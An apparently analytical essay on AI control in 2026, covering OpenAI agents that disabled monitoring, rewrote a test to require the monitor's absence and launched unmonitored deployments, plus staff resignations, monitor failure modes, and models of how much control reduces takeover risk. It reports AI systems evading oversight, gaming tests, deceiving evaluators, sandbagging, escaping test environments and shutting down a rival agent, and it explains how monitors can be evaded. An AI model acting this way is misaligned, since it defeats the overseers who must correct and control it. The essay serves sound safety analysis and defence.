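OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Same-day detection is far better than eleven months, but this record covers only the cases OpenAI knows about. Neither case received the highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

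The two agents damaged different factors in the formula. The first left coverage intact but made a timely response very unlikely. The second removed coverage from the new code. It also replaced the automated test that confirmed the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent, so a company relying on its usual tests would have seen them all pass.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had listed universal monitoring among the company's internal precautions for Astra and similar models. The October cases are consistent with this, because the monitoring covered the agents themselves. OpenAI says it has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. A company can therefore monitor every agent its staff start and still miss the deployments those agents launch, which is how a rogue internal deployment would start.

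OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The agents may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. To find out, OpenAI plans to compare matched pairs of test situations, rerun agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. Coverage falls by the same amount either way, but if the agents tend to evade monitoring, the gaps won't be random, and a company's average coverage will overstate its protection.

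The first case also began with a monitor that was too strict. According to Mynavi News, the monitor required a check but couldn't save its reasons, so the whole process halted and the researcher asked the agent to get it running again. People in a hurry will want to bypass a monitor that stops work when it breaks, and agents now do much of the repair work.

OpenAI has updated Auto-Review, an automatic reviewer that it requires for all internal use of Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that falls short. Only this second remedy would cover whatever the agents launch, and it was still in development in late October.

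### What departing staff said

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for twelve model releases, resigned at the start of October 2026. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening safeguards makes periodic failures inevitable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat* reports that he blamed the company's lack of care on its rush from one launch to the next. In passages that thezvi quotes, Robinson says that in three and a half years he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to work like those industries, with several layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

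An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is improving its security, outside evaluation and real-time monitoring. Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". Another employee, roon, defended learning from releases, arguing that this is how the company would have learned that further scaling is too dangerous.

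Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. WDBO reports he was concerned that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan to slow AI development. The plan accepts part of the concern about speed but isn't a reply to Coxon. Thezvi thinks that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture but that much of the company is too confident that good operations will be enough.

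Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI ran launches and whom it hired, so his essay is good evidence about haste. But he didn't measure how much activity the monitors missed, and people who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of staff. OpenAI's reply is also testimony, because it lists improvements under way without showing that they work. The eleven-month gap and METR's estimate of eligible traffic are measurements, or close to it.

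When a company has no measurements, testimony like Robinson's is a reason to assume lower coverage. One could test whether he is right about a particular company by counting the days between a tool's launch and its connection to the monitor, and the exceptions still open after they should have ended.

### A procedure for a small team

The first step is to prevent an agent's job from starting unless the monitor is connected. The best place for the monitor is the service that handles every request to a model. OpenAI monitors Codex this way, which makes the monitoring hard for an agent to switch off, according to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*. Monitoring is easier to switch off in evaluations, because OpenAI doesn't require it there for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna.

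Three US government bodies give similar advice. On 16 October, they published ten voluntary practices for handling AI control incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The practices include testing control measures before deploying them and sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway.

Under this rule, the agents stop working whenever the monitor fails. If the monitor is down 1% of the time, they lose almost seven hours in four weeks. The team therefore needs someone who can repair the monitor quickly, or colleagues will soon ask for an exception.

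Next, the team should measure coverage using records that the monitor doesn't produce. The company's usage accounts are a good choice, because the company has other reasons to count every token. If the accounts show that agents processed 40 trillion tokens in four weeks and the monitor logged 30 trillion, coverage is 75%. Breaking the figures down by tool would show whether the missing quarter is spread across many tools or comes from one that nobody connected. A tool that had never appeared in the monitor's log would be obvious immediately, as the contractor platforms should have been at Anthropic.

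If the monitor reads only a sample of records, the team can compare the number it read with the number expected. At a rate of 0.2%, a million records in a day should produce about 2,000 reads, give or take about 90, so a day with only 1,500 means something is wrong. Sending one marked test action a day would be far less useful, because the monitor would read one only about every 500 days.

Matching the totals would not have exposed the agent that silenced the alerts, because the monitor was still reading everything. So the team should keep sending false alerts after the test, one a day through each channel, and check that a person receives them. Agents should not have access to these checks, and someone who did not build the monitor should run them.

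The team should record every exception with an owner, a reason, the share of activity it exempts and an end date, after which monitoring resumes automatically. Standing exemptions, such as those for weaker models, should go on the same list. The coverage figure should count exempt activity as unmonitored, or a team could reach 100% by exempting everything it fails to monitor.

Finally, the company should name someone who can stop work, and a deputy for nights and weekends. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between its models in late May, but that nobody escalated it as significant. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Better monitoring coverage would not have helped, since people had already seen the warning sign.

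The company should also decide in advance which events will stop work. For example, any attempt to disable monitoring could halt the job until a person has reviewed it. That rule would have stopped both October runs, whatever the agents' motives.

### What ten people without authority could get

The ten employees from the budget example could do most of the measuring. Their colleagues don't have to change anything, but the ten need permission to read the usage accounts and the monitor's log, and they should get it in writing. OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers that autumn, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, Voice of Sikkim reports.

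They could also keep the list of exceptions. They couldn't force an exception to end, but they could write to its owner on the end date and copy in a manager. A weekly table ranking teams by coverage might achieve more, since few managers will want their team at the bottom.

They have a fair chance of getting the monitor attached to the service that handles model requests, because only the team that runs the service would need to agree. Refusing to start unmonitored jobs is much harder, because it would interrupt other people's work and need management's backing. The best time to ask is just after an incident. OpenAI had expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get round security measures, but gave it specific instructions about monitoring only after the October cases.

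They are least likely to get the authority to stop work, so a reporting process is a more realistic request. In September OpenAI introduced one that lets any employee flag possible misalignment for its safety and alignment teams to investigate, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. At the rushed developer, though, those teams may be the same ten people, so their own reports would come back to them. They would do better to find one senior manager who can halt a job and get that manager to agree beforehand on the two or three events that would justify it.

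## Finding the capability at which the measures stop working

A company can lose control of its next model even if it has connected its monitor to every agent, tested the monitor and staffed it properly, because the next model may be much better at getting past safeguards than the model the team tested. The maximum controllable capability is the highest level of capability at which control remains effective.

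The AI 2040 alignment roadmap defines a company as past this limit when its safeguards either can no longer reliably contain the model, or still contain it but use up so much compute and time that the remaining work isn't worth having. For example, a new agent might do twice as much useful work as the old one but need safeguards that reduce its output by 60%, while the old agent's safeguards reduce its output by 10%. With safeguards, the new agent does 0.8 units of work and the old one does 0.9. A cautious company would keep the old agent. A rushed one would probably run the new agent with fewer safeguards, which might fail to contain it.

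The limit depends on the company and the task as well as the model. A developer with ten reviewers and 0.3% of its compute for safety will reach the limit with a weaker model than a developer with a hundred reviewers. A model that is safe to use for writing documentation may already be too capable to control when it edits its successor's training code.

### If control gives out before handoff

Min-H is the roadmap's abbreviation for the minimum capability that handoff requires. An AI at this level can automate AI research and ongoing safety research, perhaps after further work to draw out its abilities. Min-H covers only what a model is able to do, so a scheming model can reach it.

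The roadmap's default plan is to keep building more capable models until Min-H and then stop, because AIs at that level can do the most safety research per week of delay. This works well if control holds until then, because the company can use its slack to work with very capable AIs under supervision and hand off once it has good reason to trust them.

If control measures stop working before a handoff is possible, the company's models will for a time be too capable to control but not capable enough for a handoff. If a handoff requires an AI that can do tasks four times as long as the most capable controllable AI can, and the length of tasks AIs can do doubles every four months, this period would last eight months. A developer with three weeks of slack could not wait that long.

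Uneven abilities could make the period longer. Handoff has to wait until AIs are good at their weakest relevant skill, which may well be research whose results are hard to check. Until then, control measures have to work against their strongest skills, such as programming and hacking. An AI that is barely good enough at safety research might be far beyond human level at the skills that help it evade a monitor.

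A company could instead pause at the control limit, but the roadmap advises even a responsible leading company to accept some risk of losing control early on, so that it has more time left to make the handoff safe. A safety team that can't stop its company from training stronger models may have to wait for those models before it can finish even basic research on handoff, and then rely on research by AIs it can't control.

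A company may also have no obligation to stop. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies as part of his job, complains that Anthropic has abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that a second framework it wrote has no binding rules on internal use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both as necessary for flexibility.

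### Why stronger models are harder to control

Trusted editing is probably the first type of measure to become less effective as agents improve, because it requires a weak model to understand a strong model's work well enough to rewrite it, and the capability gap between the two widens with each generation of agents. Monitoring by a trusted model should stay effective somewhat longer, since noticing that a change looks odd is easier than writing a better one.

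The team can track this gap by planting harmful changes in each new agent's work and counting how many the trusted model catches. A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% between two generations would be a clear warning, provided the planted changes are as sophisticated as those the agent could write. For trusted editing, the team should also count how often a rewrite breaks something that worked.

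Promoting a newer model to trusted status would narrow the gap, but the company would first have to establish that the model is too weak to scheme. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model could "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on a test), perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model that hid its abilities this way could become the trusted checker.

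Monitoring is the first control measure to weaken when models write out less of their reasoning, because much of a monitor's protection comes from reading that reasoning. In David Rein's test at Anthropic, a monitor with similar access to his notes would have exposed him almost immediately. GPT-6 Astra wrote out its reasoning less often even though OpenAI hadn't intended it to, so a company can lose some of this protection in a single model generation without deciding to.

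Reasoning can also become less honest without becoming shorter. Paul Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes trains them to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping (Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Such a model may learn to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss them.

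A simple test is to run the monitor twice on the same planted cases, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only its actions. If the monitor catches 90% with the reasoning and 50% without it, the reasoning adds 40 percentage points. If the next model's figures are 60% and 50%, that benefit has fallen to 10 points.

Models that recognise tests threaten untrusted monitoring first. It uses staged cases to deter the checking model from dishonesty, and these work only if the model can't tell them from real ones. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and admits that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

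Staged cases can still deter a checker that recognises most of them. If they make up 5% of what the checker reads and one real record in a million is harmful, there are more than 50,000 staged cases for each real harmful record. A checker that recognises 99% of the staged cases, and approves every harmful action it believes is real, fails more than 500 tests for each real harmful action it lets through, so the company should notice. But a checker that mistakes only one staged case in 100,000 for real fails about one test for every two real harmful actions it lets through. The deterrent could therefore look sound for a long time and then fail quickly.

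If a checker does almost perfectly on staged cases while people keep finding ordinary faults that it missed in real ones, it may be recognising the tests. A real model playing the attacker in a control evaluation may also realise that it is being tested. If it holds back, the company will overestimate how capable a model its safeguards can contain.

Monitoring fails at its last step when people can't follow the work well enough to decide whether an alert is serious. Human understanding already limits how fast people can check safety research, and it limits alert review in the same way. The team can test for this by having two people review the same alert independently. If reviewers disagree more often with each new model, or more of them say they can't tell, human review is adding less and less protection.

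Finally, a model may act faster than anyone can respond, and delayed monitoring would fail first. The 30 hours of warning in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack would shrink to three hours if the agents were ten times as fast, and to 18 minutes if they were a hundred times as fast. OpenAI's fastest well-documented response also took 18 minutes.

The warning sign is that a red team can complete a harmful action in less time than the company takes to stop a job in its surprise drills. Blocking actions can still work at that point, but the delays may be more than the company will accept. If so, it has reached the limit of control even though its safeguards still work.

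One new model could weaken several safeguards that each looked adequate with its predecessor. If the model writes out less of its reasoning, a weak checker will have more trouble following it, and people will need longer to understand alerts about it, which leaves them less time to respond.

### How much the safeguards contributed in 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change largely to behaviour in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the restrictions of its test environment. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources,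 it shut down a rival.

This shows a tendency to break rules under pressure, not a plan to take over, and "low" is a verbal rating that can't be converted into a probability of takeover. Another change in the same report may matter more for locating the control limit. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its best tests of task performance had saturated. Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer measure how much more capable the latest one is.

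The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies less on safeguards than the rating might suggest. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present throughout the model and that nobody has noticed. It thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from internal use if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model were misaligned throughout and nobody knew.

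That last case is the closest to scheming, which control is supposed to withstand. Anthropic is therefore least confident in its safeguards where a rushed developer would most need them. The low overall rating depends heavily on the claims that its models are neither very capable of hidden harm nor badly misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument could be flawed if its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, or if models change suddenly as they get larger.

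In its October review, METR likewise attributed the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to the safeguards, according to Diario TI. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, but Anthropic redacted nothing from it, and METR didn't change its conclusions when the company reviewed it before publication.

In May, METR (2026) had already agreed with Anthropic, on similar grounds, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. For instance, the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

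METR (2026) reviewed the same model's sabotage risk in March, relying partly on the model's uneventful weeks of public use. The review also found that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

These are reasonable grounds for calling a particular model safe, but they stop applying when a more capable model replaces it. A year without a disaster is mostly evidence that the developer's past models were unable or not inclined to cause one, and much weaker evidence that its safeguards would hold against a model that was able and willing.

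The timing of an assessment matters as well as its quality, because a model that a company uses only internally could exceed the capability at which its control measures stop working, months before a public release would prompt anyone to check. METR (2026) argues in its June progress report that repeated assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

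### How soon a company could reach the limit

One way to estimate the timing is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 17% in exactly four weeks and by 19% in a full month, which is a quarter of a doubling. The formula for growth over *t* days with a doubling time of *d* days is:

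**growth = 2^(t/d) − 1**

The doubling time may be shorter than four months. In January, METR (2026) wrote that horizons had increased about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months.

Progress may have sped up since. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If growth in the time horizon sped up in proportion, the horizon would double every two months instead of every four.

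| Doubling time | Growth in 2 weeks | Growth in 4 weeks | Growth in 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8% | 17% | 38% |
| 3.5 months | 10% | 20% | 44% |
| 2 months | 17% | 38% | 89% |

The two-month row is speculative. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed. If the earlier doubling time was four months, that range implies growth of 23% to 61% in four weeks. These figures could be too high, because recent four-month estimates may already include some of the acceleration.

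METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, which would make further acceleration more likely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, thezvi notes. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on their analysis, but outsiders can't properly check it because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company says protect information that could help competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic complained that the report was missing too much, and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

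The estimate is also hard to compare with the roadmap's warning level. In the roadmap, scheming is forecast to become a serious concern at roughly the point where AI triples the labour going into AI research. METR's doubling refers to the speed of progress, which also depends on compute. Tripling the labour could well increase the speed less than threefold, so a company progressing twice as fast may be closer to the warning level than it would seem from comparing a doubling with a tripling.

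Even in the slowest row of the table, four weeks of slack makes little difference. If a company's models can do 20-hour tasks and its control limit is at 80 hours, it will reach the limit in two doublings, or eight months. Using all of its slack postpones that to nine months. Spending the extra month improving the safeguards could raise the limit itself, but pausing without improving them only delays the problem.

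The company also doesn't know where the limit is. If its estimate of 80 hours could be off by a factor of two either way, the date could be off by four months either way, which is more than four times its slack. Models also improve in jumps rather than by a steady 17% every four weeks. If a new model arrives every four months, capability doubles all at once. The company could go from comfortably below the limit to well past it on the day it starts using a new model, so it needs to test the safeguards against that model before any agent runs on it.

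The time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace in a task, not how long the model can work by itself, and METR warns that people often overstate its precision. It leaves out much of what determines whether control works, including stealth and the ability to anticipate an adversary, two of the agents' weak points in early 2026. If those skills improve faster than the horizon does, the company will reach the limit sooner than the calculation predicts.

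Task length also doesn't measure what a model wants, how many copies are running or whether the company can read its reasoning. Astra's shorter written reasoning probably lowered OpenAI's control limit for a given level of ability, and a graph of task length would not show that. Public measurements can also be out of date. Amodei says Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June. If task length doubles every four months, a delay that long could put a company's internal models a full doubling ahead of anything the public can test.

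### Control past the limit

A company that passes the limit could leave its measures running, since even a weak monitor catches something. One view is that this gives false comfort. Managers might continue to rely on the measures' charts of coverage and closed alerts when deciding how widely to use the model, and staff might put off harder decisions because a safeguard seemed to be in place.

Greenblatt took a more favourable view in 2025, when he thought that makeshift control might still help modestly with systems much stronger than people could reliably contain. This is plausible, because even a very capable AI may not know everything the company can see, and may need many steps to succeed. A small chance of being caught at each step could persuade it to wait, or give the company one clear piece of evidence before it is too late. But the AI would also be better at working out what the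 company can see, so the chances of catching each step are probably not independent.

Whether such measures help overall depends on how the company behaves once it has them. If a model beyond the limit carries a 60% risk of takeover and makeshift control removes a tenth of that, the risk falls to 54%. But the measures do more harm than good if confidence in them leads the company to take chances that add more than six percentage points to the risk. These could include giving the model access to its successor's training or staying beyond the limit for longer.

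False confidence in the measures is therefore most dangerous at a company whose managers would have stopped without them. If management would go ahead whatever the safety team said, as the ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario have to assume, the measures have less effect on its decisions, and a small chance of catching something is worth having. The team should still tell management in writing which safeguards it no longer trusts with the new model, and stop citing those safeguards' old catch rates.

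## Calculating the reduction, with a worked example

Until its models pass the limit of control, a company can estimate how much its control measures reduce takeover risk by multiplying the starting risk by the reachable share, coverage, detection rate and timely response. The example below compares a well-run control programme with a rushed one. The first five rows are assumptions, and the rest are calculated from them.

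| | Well-run | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk (assumed) | 40% | 40% |
| Reachable share (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coverage (assumed) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Detection rate (assumed) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Timely response (assumed) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of stopping a harmful action | 0.504 | 0.14 |
| Reduction in takeover risk | 10.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Risk that remains | 29.9% | 37.2% |

The well-run programme removes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.504, or about 10 percentage points, which is a quarter of the starting risk. The rushed one removes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.14, or about 3 points, which is 7% of the starting risk. Even perfect monitoring would remove only 20 points, because it cannot affect half of the risk.

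The assumed coverage has the most support. CNA reported that METR's range for OpenAI was 75% to 94%, so 0.9 is near the top of that range and 0.7 is just below it.

There is little evidence on detection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of the four break-ins by Anthropic's models, or 75%. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and a break-in is easier to recognise than careful sabotage. The scan also came after the harm, so the rate of timely response was zero. Hidden aims planted in a successor model may be harder to detect. Anthropic expects narrowly targeted bad behaviour, such as a backdoor planted through training data, to be especially hard to catch, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

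The reachable share is the weakest input because nobody has measured it. The rushed programme removes 1.4 points if the share is 0.25 and 4.2 points if it is 0.75.

The same programmes achieve much less, in percentage points, if the starting risk is low:

| Assumed starting risk | Well-run | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 40% | 10.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
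| 1% | 0.25 points | 0.07 points |

If the takeover risk before control measures is 1%, the rushed programme would prevent a takeover at about one in 1,400 such companies. The fractions of the risk removed are still a quarter and 7%.

### Which improvement is worth most in four weeks

The next table raises one factor of the rushed programme at a time to the well-run level, again from a 40% starting risk.

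| Change | Reduction | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 points | – |
| Coverage from 0.7 to 0.9 | 3.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Detection from 0.5 to 0.7 | 3.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Timely response from 0.4 to 0.8 | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| All three | 10.1 points | 7.3 points |

Faster response reduces risk the most, partly because the example gives it the most room to improve. But raising one factor at a time by only 0.1 still gains the most for response, at 0.7 points, compared with 0.6 for detection and 0.4 for coverage, because the same increase has more effect on a factor that starts lower.

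Improving response also suits a four-week schedule. Setting up an on-call rota and finding a manager who will stop jobs requires no research, whereas better detection may require a new monitor and another round of testing. But response has to reach 0.56 to match the benefit of raising detection to 0.7, so if the team can raise response only to 0.5 in four weeks, it would do better to improve detection.

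Even the 0.4 figure depends on AI closing most of the alerts. A team that reads a random 8% of alerts can respond in time to at most 8% of them, which limits the reduction to 0.6 points.

Coverage becomes the most valuable factor to improve if the AI acts where there is little monitoring. Suppose the monitor covers 70% of all activity but only 10% of the systems an AI would use to take over. The rushed programme then removes 0.4 points, and raising coverage of those systems to 70% would remove another 2.4. A team that doesn't know how much of those systems its monitor covers should find out before it spends its weeks on response.

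### Repeated attempts

The calculation so far treats a takeover attempt as one action that the company either stops or doesn't. If the AI needs several actions or tries several times, the result depends on whether catching it once ends the scheme.

| Assumption | Well-run | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one try | 10.1 points | 2.8 points |
| The AI needs three actions, and one catch ends the scheme | 17.6 points | 7.3 points |
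| The AI needs one success and gets three tries | 2.6 points | 0.05 points |

In the middle row, the rushed programme lets each action through 86% of the time, so all three get through 64% of the time (0.86³) and the company stops the scheme 36% of the time. In the bottom row, the company has to stop the AI three times in a row, which happens 0.3% of the time (0.14³). The monitor is equally good in both rows, but the reduction differs by a factor of more than 100.

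Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* gives some reason to hope for the middle row. It suggests that once a developer has caught one attempt, catching the others is probably easy. Engineers who know what an attack looks like can search for similar ones, but only if the company gives them time.

### A catch that leads to no lasting change

Between these extremes, a catch may or may not bring the scheme to an end. Let *q* be the chance that the company stops an attempt, and *f* the chance that the catch leads to a change that lasts, such as withdrawing the model. If the AI can otherwise keep trying, each attempt ends in one of three ways: it succeeds (1 − *q*), the company ends the scheme (*qf*), or everything goes back to where it was. Only the first two settle the matter, so the chance that the company eventually wins is:

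**qf / (qf + 1 − q)**

| Chance that a catch ends the scheme | Well-run | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 6.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 3.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A well-run programme at a company that usually ignores its findings is therefore not much better than a rushed programme at a company that always acts on them.

The obvious lasting change is to stop using a model that has tried to escape. Redwood Research calls this the "catch-then-shut-down plan" and thinks it plausible that developers will adopt it. Shlegeris is wary of counting on them to do so, and discusses why in Consistently Candid's interview about Redwood's work, *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that safety researchers should plan for developers who knowingly deploy a scheming model. In the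 extreme case it considers, evidence of scheming has no direct value.

The record from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work and repaired safeguards after their agents attacked real organisations. But OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before this became public. OpenAI could have responded without disclosing the incident, but outsiders couldn't press for changes until they knew about it.

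A written promise to act on a catch may not ensure action either. thezvi says in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a rule can always do so, and that rules work only where staff believe in their purpose. For a company under pressure from a close rival, 50% seems a generous value for *f*.

### Failures that occur together

The middle row of the repeated-attempts table assumes that the company gets three independent chances to catch the AI, but in practice one fault can remove all three. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, while the model's instructions said they weren't connected, so the four incidents Anthropic counts are closer to a single failure than to four independent ones.

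Suppose the rushed programme's 14% chance of stopping each action is an average. In 80% of cases a shared fault keeps the company from detecting anything, and in the other 20% the company stops each action 70% of the time. An AI that needs three actions would then fail 19% of the time instead of 36%, and the reduction in takeover risk would fall from 7.3 percentage points to 3.9. Extra layers of monitoring add little when they all depend on the same logging system or the same ten people.

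Some systems can also be better protected than others on all three measures. Suppose half of a rushed company's systems have coverage of 0.9, detection of 0.7 and response of 0.7, while the other half have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are the same as before (0.7, 0.5 and 0.4). If an AI picks its target at random, the company stops 23% of attempts, more than the 14% from multiplying the averages. If the AI picks a system in the weaker half, the company stops 1.5%, and the reduction is 0.3 points.

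An AI can exploit this only if it knows which half is which. Kumari reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may understand its oversight better than its researchers believe, and that this would weaken its confidence that the models can't exploit gaps.

Bad news about a model can also change two inputs at once. Anthropic raised its August risk rating partly because of concern that models might make their actions less visible to monitoring, according to ITmedia. An estimator who shares this concern might raise the starting risk from 40% to 50% and lower the rushed detection rate from 0.5 to 0.35. The reduction then falls from 2.8 points to about 2.5, even though the starting risk is higher.

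### An AI that waits

Deterrence changes the result too. If an AI would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, it tries only when its chance of being caught is below 50%. The well-run programme, with a 50.4% chance of catching it, just deters it, but the rushed programme's chance is far too low.

If the deterred AI never gets a better opportunity, the well-run programme removes all 20 reachable points instead of 10. If the AI waits and acts after handoff, the programme removes none of them. Deterring the AI therefore cuts risk more than catching it only if waiting fails more than half the time, perhaps because the company replaces the model before handoff with one that doesn't share its aims. A rushed company that lets each model help train the next can't rely on the replacement having different aims.

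Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances, so a monitor with poor coverage might work for a while if the AI believes the monitor is effective. But a company can gain less from bluffing as models come to understand their oversight better. A deterred AI also leaves no evidence, so managers may conclude that it had no harmful intentions.

### Effects outside the formula

Control may let a developer use a capable AI for safety research that would otherwise be too dangerous to delegate. Suppose AI help triples the pace of this research, so that four weeks produce twelve weeks of work. If each of the eight extra weeks removes a quarter of a point of risk, that adds 2 points to the reduction, nearly as much as the rushed programme removes directly.

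The best evidence that AI can speed up research this much is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. But that progress was in making models more capable, where results are easier to check than in safety research. Faster capability research also leaves the company less time for safety work.

The gain from using the AI for safety research counts as a benefit of control only if the company would not have used the AI this way without control measures. A rushed developer probably would have. In that case, control helps only by stopping sabotage of the research, which the formula already includes.

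Catching an attempt may also lead the company to devote more time and resources to safety. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that a developer that kept using a scheming model would at least drastically increase the share of resources it devotes to the problem. The pauses of 2026 support this, though they lasted only days or weeks.

This benefit depends on how likely a catch is. If there is a 25% chance that the AI makes an attempt that control can reach, the rushed programme has a 3.5% chance of catching it and the well-run one has a 12.6% chance. If a catch gains enough time to cut the risk from other routes from 40% to 20%, the extra benefit averages 0.7 percentage points for the rushed programme and 2.5 for the well-run one. The benefit would be larger if rivals also slowed down on hearing of the catch, but the company would have to publish it first.

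Finally, control may make leaders confident enough to go faster. The rushed programme leaves a risk of 37.2%, so its whole benefit disappears if overconfidence raises that risk by about a thirteenth. The well-run programme's benefit would disappear only if its remaining risk rose by a third, so overconfidence can much more easily turn a weak programme into a net harm.

No direct evidence shows that control measures have made a company speed up, though there are signs of the attitude that would lead to it. Nathan Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, reproduced by thezvi, includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and its heavy spending on compute to accelerate AI research. But competition explains both at least as well as confidence in safeguards does.

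### Published estimates of what control contributes

No developer, evaluator or research group appears to have published an estimate of how much control measures alone reduce the risk of AI takeover, so the figures of 3 and 10 points cannot be checked directly against other estimates.

The closest published claims are qualitative. Redwood Research's original essay argued that control might "substantially reduce risk" and that developers should invest in it at least about as much as in alignment. Most people would call a fall from 40% to 30% substantial, but perhaps not a fall from 40% to 37%. The essay had a committed developer in mind, so it is compatible with either result for a rushed one.

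Both results are also much smaller than the 68-point gap between Greenblatt's most and least careful plans, but this is a very weak check because the gap reflects much more than control.

Anthropic comes closest to rating the safeguards themselves. Its August risk report calls them "somewhat likely" to be effective against hidden, pervasive misalignment. If that means 60%, it is higher than the well-run programme's 50% for a single action and far higher than the rushed programme's 14%, but lower than the 88% the well-run programme reaches when an AI needs three actions and one catch ends the scheme. Anthropic was assessing particular models with limited abilities, though, and its claim covers catastrophic harm in general, so its rating can't simply replace the three monitoring factors for a more capable successor.

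### Why the ratings are in words

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. METR also gave its risk assessments in words rather than numbers.

There are good reasons to avoid putting a number on takeover risk. Nobody can check a takeover probability against a record of past takeovers, and readers might mistake a judgement such as "0.4%" for a measurement. A company that only has to decide whether a risk is below its limit may not need to know by how much. METR does publish numbers when it can measure something, as it did with Anthropic's speed-up.

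Words are also easier to agree on than numbers. Giving each of the four companies in METR's pilot a number would have ranked them, which METR wanted to avoid. One reader commented beneath the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". An evaluator in that position risks less by choosing a word that both sides can accept.

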